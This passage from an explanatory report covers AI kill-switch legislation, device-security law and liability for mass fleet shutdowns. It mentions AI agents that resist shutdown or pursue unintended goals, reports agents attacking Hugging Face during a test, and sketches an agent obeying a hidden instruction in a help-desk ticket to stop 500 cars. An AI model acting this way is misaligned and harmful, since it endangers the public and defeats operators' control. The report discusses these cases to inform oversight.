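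Where possible, the company should have the backup running before it stops the AI. If the AI is already sending harmful commands, waiting could make things worse, so the company can instead block the AI's commands immediately and let the cars finish their journeys on their own. Occasionally running without the AI for an hour, at a quiet time of day, would show whether the cars and staff can cope.

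### What would the AI Kill Switch Act do?

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

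These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the head of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The department would have to consider graduated measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a company to act after a "covered incident". This includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident would also count if an AI system interfered with its own shutdown or pursued a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

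Within 48 hours, the company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a missed deadline would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

The bill doesn't clearly cover either the Fable 5 suspension or the Hugging Face attack, although Lieu's office says it addresses the problems behind both. It allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, whereas the government acted against Fable 5 because it feared one. The bill also excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A court might decide that the exclusion ends once an agent attacks a real company, but the text is unclear on this.

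The bill also isn't aimed at a malicious owner. If a manufacturer told an AI agent to disable its customers' cars and the agent obeyed, the manufacturer would have intended the result, so the government might need to rely on other laws.

### The Senate bill and California's expert panel

US Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. He said the companies, not the federal government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the attempt by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

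Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. He also asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That concern applies more to a broad requirement like Kennedy's than to the House bill, which covers only very large developers.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down. He worried that it would stifle innovation and thought the smaller models it exempted could be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). On 18 September 2026 he ordered state officials to convene experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order didn't itself require companies to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California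 AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a report that recommends requiring companies to develop verified plans for shutting down their models and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the report. Companies would have to test ways a shutdown could fail, including outsiders gaining access to the controls, according to *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* by Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan and would like it to go further.

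Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could issue an emergency order only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. A company could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. California's emergency services office would investigate after each order.

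| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a shutdown? | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | The state, if the company fails to act |
| When? | After a covered incident | When the company decides | Before or during a catastrophe |
| Status | Introduced in the House | Fast-track attempt blocked | Not law |

Neither federal bill was likely to become law soon. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House was unlikely to do anything substantial before the midterm elections. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

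California's legislators could take up the recommendations as early as 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But an ordinary law passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028, Wiblin says. A two-thirds vote in both houses could put it into effect immediately, and a special session could also bring the date forward.

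### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

A company may hesitate to shut down a model that earns it billions of dollars, especially if the people in danger aren't its customers. It may also disagree with the government about the risk. If officials had the power to order a shutdown, somebody without a financial interest could make the decision. Lieu argues that the government already improvises such decisions, as it did with Fable 5, and that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. Clear rules could protect companies as well as the public by limiting when officials could act and letting companies appeal.

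Government powers would probably do little to stop a fleet shutdown already under way. Under the House bill, the Secretary would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other senior officials before issuing an order, while the Stryker attackers needed only three hours. The power would be more useful for preventing a second shutdown, particularly if many organisations used the same faulty model.

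A wrongful order could do serious harm before anyone corrected it. Officials might misread the evidence, or use the power to punish a company they disliked. Under the House bill, a company that waited the full 48 hours to appeal might not get an answer from the Secretary for a week. A hospital or transport company that depended on the model might run out of workarounds well before then. The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but doesn't specifically require officials to check what else it would stop. California's least-restrictive rule is better here, though officials would still need to know which services depended on the model.

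The switch would also be a valuable target, because an intruder who could trigger it might stop thousands of services without breaking into any of them. A company could guard against this by confirming each shutdown order by phone and requiring two people to approve a full shutdown of the model. It could still let one employee suspend a single dangerous agent immediately.

Some copies would remain outside any government's reach. Once a developer has published a model for download, people can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't switch it off. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, quoted by IT Brew, compares a universal AI kill switch to trying to shut down the internet globally. An attacker could also move to a model from another company or country.

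This is a strong objection to relying on a public kill switch alone, but a weaker one to having a switch at all. A switch for a large company's service could still stop the many agents running on it. An organisation can also protect its devices from copies of the AI that no government can reach, because its management system can reject those copies' credentials wherever they are running.

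## What does the law require of those who can shut down a fleet?

The main EU, UN and US rules require many manufacturers and operators to protect or restrict remote access to devices, but none limits how many devices one key, account or AI agent may disable. A company could let one account stop 100,000 cars and probably still comply, as long as it guarded the account well and could show it had managed the risk.

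| Rule | Who must comply? | Which devices or systems? | What does it require of remote access? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers and users of the AI system | Some AI in infrastructure and regulated products | Logs, human oversight, robustness | 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, 2 August 2028 for products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers | Most connected products, but not cars or medical devices | Protection against unauthorised access, security updates | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most duties from 11 December 2027 |
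| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in important sectors | Their own networks and computers | Access control, backup plans, checks on suppliers | Through national laws due by 17 October 2024 |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Vehicle manufacturers | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | Managed cyber risks, safe updates | In the EU, new models from July 2022 and all new vehicles from July 2024 |
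| US connected-vehicle rule | Importers and carmakers | Passenger vehicles | No connectivity or self-driving software from suppliers tied to China or Russia | Software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 |
| Lithuania's energy law | Operators of power installations | Solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts | No remote control by suppliers from countries Lithuania considers a threat | New installations from 1 May 2025, existing ones from 1 May 2026 |

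### When would the EU AI Act cover an AI system that controls devices?

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready (Council of the EU, 2026).

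*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act specifies what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The log for an infrastructure system might therefore comply without listing the devices each command reached.

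Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including a way for someone to halt the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for infrastructure, so one person could approve an AI system's proposal to disconnect 100,000 solar inverters.

Article 15 requires the system to cope with errors and resist tampering, which may mean having backup equipment or a fail-safe plan. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must keep its logs for at least six months.

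It is harder to tell which AI systems these duties cover. Under the amended EU law, an AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance or convenience counts only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower on infrastructure, covering AI only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. They exclude a system that analyses traffic without changing it, even though its failure might affect the availability of services. This could be a serious gap, because a mass shutdown is mainly a loss of availability and could stop a hundred thousand inverters without physically damaging any of them.

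The draft also covers only organisations that a government has designated as critical, according to law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). It includes AI that adjusts traffic lights, but not AI that only monitors a grid's cybersecurity. However, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also accepts that an AI system is a safety component if its failure would be dangerous, whatever its purpose. The law itself includes this second test and takes priority over guidelines, so a court might interpret the category more broadly than the draft does.

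Suppose an AI system decides when 200,000 home inverters reduce their output. If a mistake could black out a region, the second test would seem to cover the system, even if its owner called it an optimisation tool. On the Commission's reading, though, the system would not be covered if its owner weren't a designated organisation. An AI agent that can wipe a company's laptops and phones would normally fall outside the category, because ordinary office computers aren't on the list of infrastructure.

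For cars, the EU AI Act relies mostly on vehicle law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Act's logging and oversight requirements won't apply directly to a robotaxi's driving software, even after August 2028, unless the EU adds them to its vehicle rules.

AI systems already in use when the duties start are also exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private grid operator could install an AI system in November 2027 and never have to comply, as long as nobody redesigned it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

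### What do the cybersecurity laws require?

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers phones, laptops, inverters and robot vacuums, and any remote service from the manufacturer that they need in order to work. Manufacturers must protect these products against unauthorised access, keep essential functions available after an incident, and fix security flaws, usually for at least five years. They must also report severe security incidents within 24 hours of learning about them.

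DJI would probably have breached these rules by failing to limit one owner's credential to one vacuum. The Act would do less about a case like Deye's, where the manufacturer apparently decided to disable the inverters, because a manufacturer that uses its own access isn't an unauthorised intruder. Its customers might still have a claim under consumer or contract law.

NIS2 regulates organisations rather than products, in sectors such as energy, transport, health and the manufacture of medical devices and vehicles. They must control access to their systems, prepare backups and consider the security of their suppliers. They must also give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. NIS2 would normally cover a company like Stryker for its work in the EU, but it doesn't specifically require a second administrator to approve a mass wipe.

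UN Regulation 155 requires a vehicle manufacturer to show the authorities how it manages cyber risks before it can sell a new model. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through the manufacturer's central servers and staff who misuse their access, so it covers the danger of a fleet-wide command. But manufacturers mostly choose their own protections. They can keep a remote connection like the one Ruter found on its Yutong bus if they convince the authorities that they have managed the risk.

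Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering and make sure that a car can return to its earlier software or reach a safe state if an update fails. If installing an update while the car is moving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must show how it prevents this.

*Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025) compared 16 standards and regulations for connected vehicles and found that only a few were legally binding, mainly the two UN regulations, the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's data protection law. It also found that enforcement often depends on a carmaker's influence over its suppliers, because many standards don't bind suppliers directly. A small bus manufacturer may struggle to make a large software company change its update service.

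A company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million under the AI Act's high-risk rules and up to €25 million under the Cyber Resilience Act. NIS2 requires national laws to set the maximum fine at €20 million or more for the most important organisations of that size. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies it supervises directly. For the same company, that would be about €137,000 a day. A vehicle manufacturer that breaks the UN rules can lose its approval to sell the model, which could cost far more than a fine.

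### Should the rules depend on where a supplier comes from?

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bars carmakers from selling passenger vehicles whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from suppliers with close enough ties to China or Russia. A Chinese-controlled carmaker can't avoid the rule by building the car in the United States. Wilful violations can lead to prison. The rule doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it wouldn't apply to a full-sized Yutong bus.

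Lithuania's parliament took a different approach in November 2024. Operators of large solar parks can still use Chinese inverters, but they must prevent the manufacturer from controlling them remotely. The law's threshold of 100 kilowatts excludes ordinary homes, even though home inverters alone could add up to the 3 gigawatts that worried DNV.

The case for rules like these is that a government can force a manufacturer to misuse its access. China's intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese company's good intentions may not protect its foreign customers. Testing a device doesn't solve this problem, because a later update could make it harmful.

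The opposing view is that remote access is dangerous whoever built the device. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* attributes the risks Ruter found to over-the-air updates, not to where the bus came from. Norway's transport ministry also found that suppliers' direct access was a concern for modern buses in general. The US directive that took Anthropic's models offline showed that governments other than China's can compel a supplier too.

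The six mass shutdowns described earlier mostly support this second view. A restriction on Chinese and Russian suppliers might have prevented the Deye shutdown, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack on Stryker, the interference in Texas or CrowdStrike's faulty update. It wouldn't have protected Viasat either, because the attackers got into an American company's network. But past cases are weak evidence about what a government might do in a war, because it would have good reason to hide such a power until then.

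Limiting every supplier's remote access would reduce the danger more than banning suppliers from particular countries. A country-based ban makes more sense for devices that owners can't isolate from the manufacturer, especially when many people depend on them. But Norway's transport ministry was worried about dependence on a few suppliers, and a ban could deepen that dependence.

### How did China respond to the Wuhan stoppage?

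China stopped issuing permits for new driverless vehicles in April 2026, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star that relies on unnamed sources. The sources said the industry ministry and two other agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis or driverless trials and told local governments to carry out safety reviews.

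China suspended new autonomous vehicle permits after a Baidu outage, preventing companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new trials or expanding to other cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension, and the ministries it questioned did not respond.

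The suspension seems to be ending gradually. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report, says that some cities began issuing permits again after the national review finished in late June. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. These details again come from unnamed sources, but Momenta announced its licence publicly. Wuhan residents had also filmed Baidu's cars back on the road since early July, some with safety drivers inside.

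Suspending permits can strongly pressure companies to fix a problem, because it threatens their growth. But neither Baidu nor the government had explained the Wuhan stoppage when permits resumed, so other companies had little public information about what to fix. China is drafting national safety rules for highly automated vehicles.

*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the United States had no federal safety law for self-driving cars as of May 2026. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, was still a draft. Gioino writes that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. The city's emergency chief, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance". States can still act, as California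 did in October 2023 when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### Does any rule limit how many devices one account can disable?

Britain's Smart Energy Code comes closest to a legal safeguard against mass shutdown, because it requires limits on critical commands to smart meters. But suppliers choose their own limits, and the Code does not ensure that these are low enough to prevent a mass shutdown.

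None of the other rules or proposals limits how many devices can be shut down at once. India's rules for lenders control how quickly a bank can restrict a borrower's phone, and China's suspension temporarily kept robotaxi fleets from growing. CISA's advice to require a second approval isn't law, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is about stopping AI models.

EU regulators might be able to fill part of this gap without a new law. NIS2 requires security measures proportionate to the risk, and an authority could decide that a transport company doesn't meet that standard if a single account can shut down its whole fleet. Until an authority or court makes such a decision, companies have little legal reason to adopt a rate cap.

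A single legal limit for all fleets would work badly because a limit that suits office laptops would be far too high for home ventilators. The law could instead require each organisation to set a limit, justify it to a regulator and have someone outside the management system enforce it. Regulators could start with devices that can endanger people or the power grid, and make an exception for urgent safety recalls.

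### Who is liable when an AI agent sends the command?

An AI agent can't pay compensation, so courts look for a person or company behind it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

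These decisions make it harder to blame the AI, but they don't settle which company should pay. Suppose a robotaxi company's AI agent reads a help-desk ticket containing a hidden instruction. It stops 500 cars in traffic, and a passenger is injured. Four parties might be liable:

| Who? | Main argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person who hid the instruction | They meant to stop the cars | The police may never find them |
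| The robotaxi company | It gave the agent too much power | Its precautions may have been normal for the industry |
| The agent's developer | The agent followed a stranger's instruction | Other agents have the same weakness |
| The car manufacturer | The cars stopped in live traffic | The command came from the genuine management system |

The passenger could probably sue more than one of them. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, should make this easier. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so the passenger would have to prove that it was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer stays responsible for defects in software it still controls, such as updates. An attacker's exploiting a defect wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed the passenger.

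Courts still have to decide when an AI agent is defective. If an agent obeys one hidden instruction in a thousand, its developer could argue that no available model does better. The passenger could reply that a product with that weakness should never have had the power to stop 500 cars. This argument might work better against the robotaxi company, but the EU rules on defective products don't cover a company that uses a product carelessly. Such claims fall under national negligence laws, which vary. The European Commission proposed common rules to help people bring negligence claims over AI, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

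The new EU rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a business's lost profits or work files. An employee whose family photos disappeared in a mass wipe might be able to claim, while the employer would have to rely on its contracts, which often limit what a supplier has to pay. Delta Air Lines says CrowdStrike's outage cost it about $500 million, and CrowdStrike argues that their contract limits its liability to far less. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could get around that limit.

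Proving who was responsible may be just as difficult. If the agent shared an administrator's account, the robotaxi company might not be able to prove which of them had stopped the cars. Under the new EU rules, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This gives companies another reason to keep good logs, although a court can't order them to produce records that never existed.

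People harmed indirectly may have the weakest claims. If an ambulance got stuck behind the stopped cars and its patient died, the family would have to show that the patient would probably have survived without the delay. In many countries they would also have to convince a court that the death was a foreseeable enough result of the shutdown to hold the company responsible.
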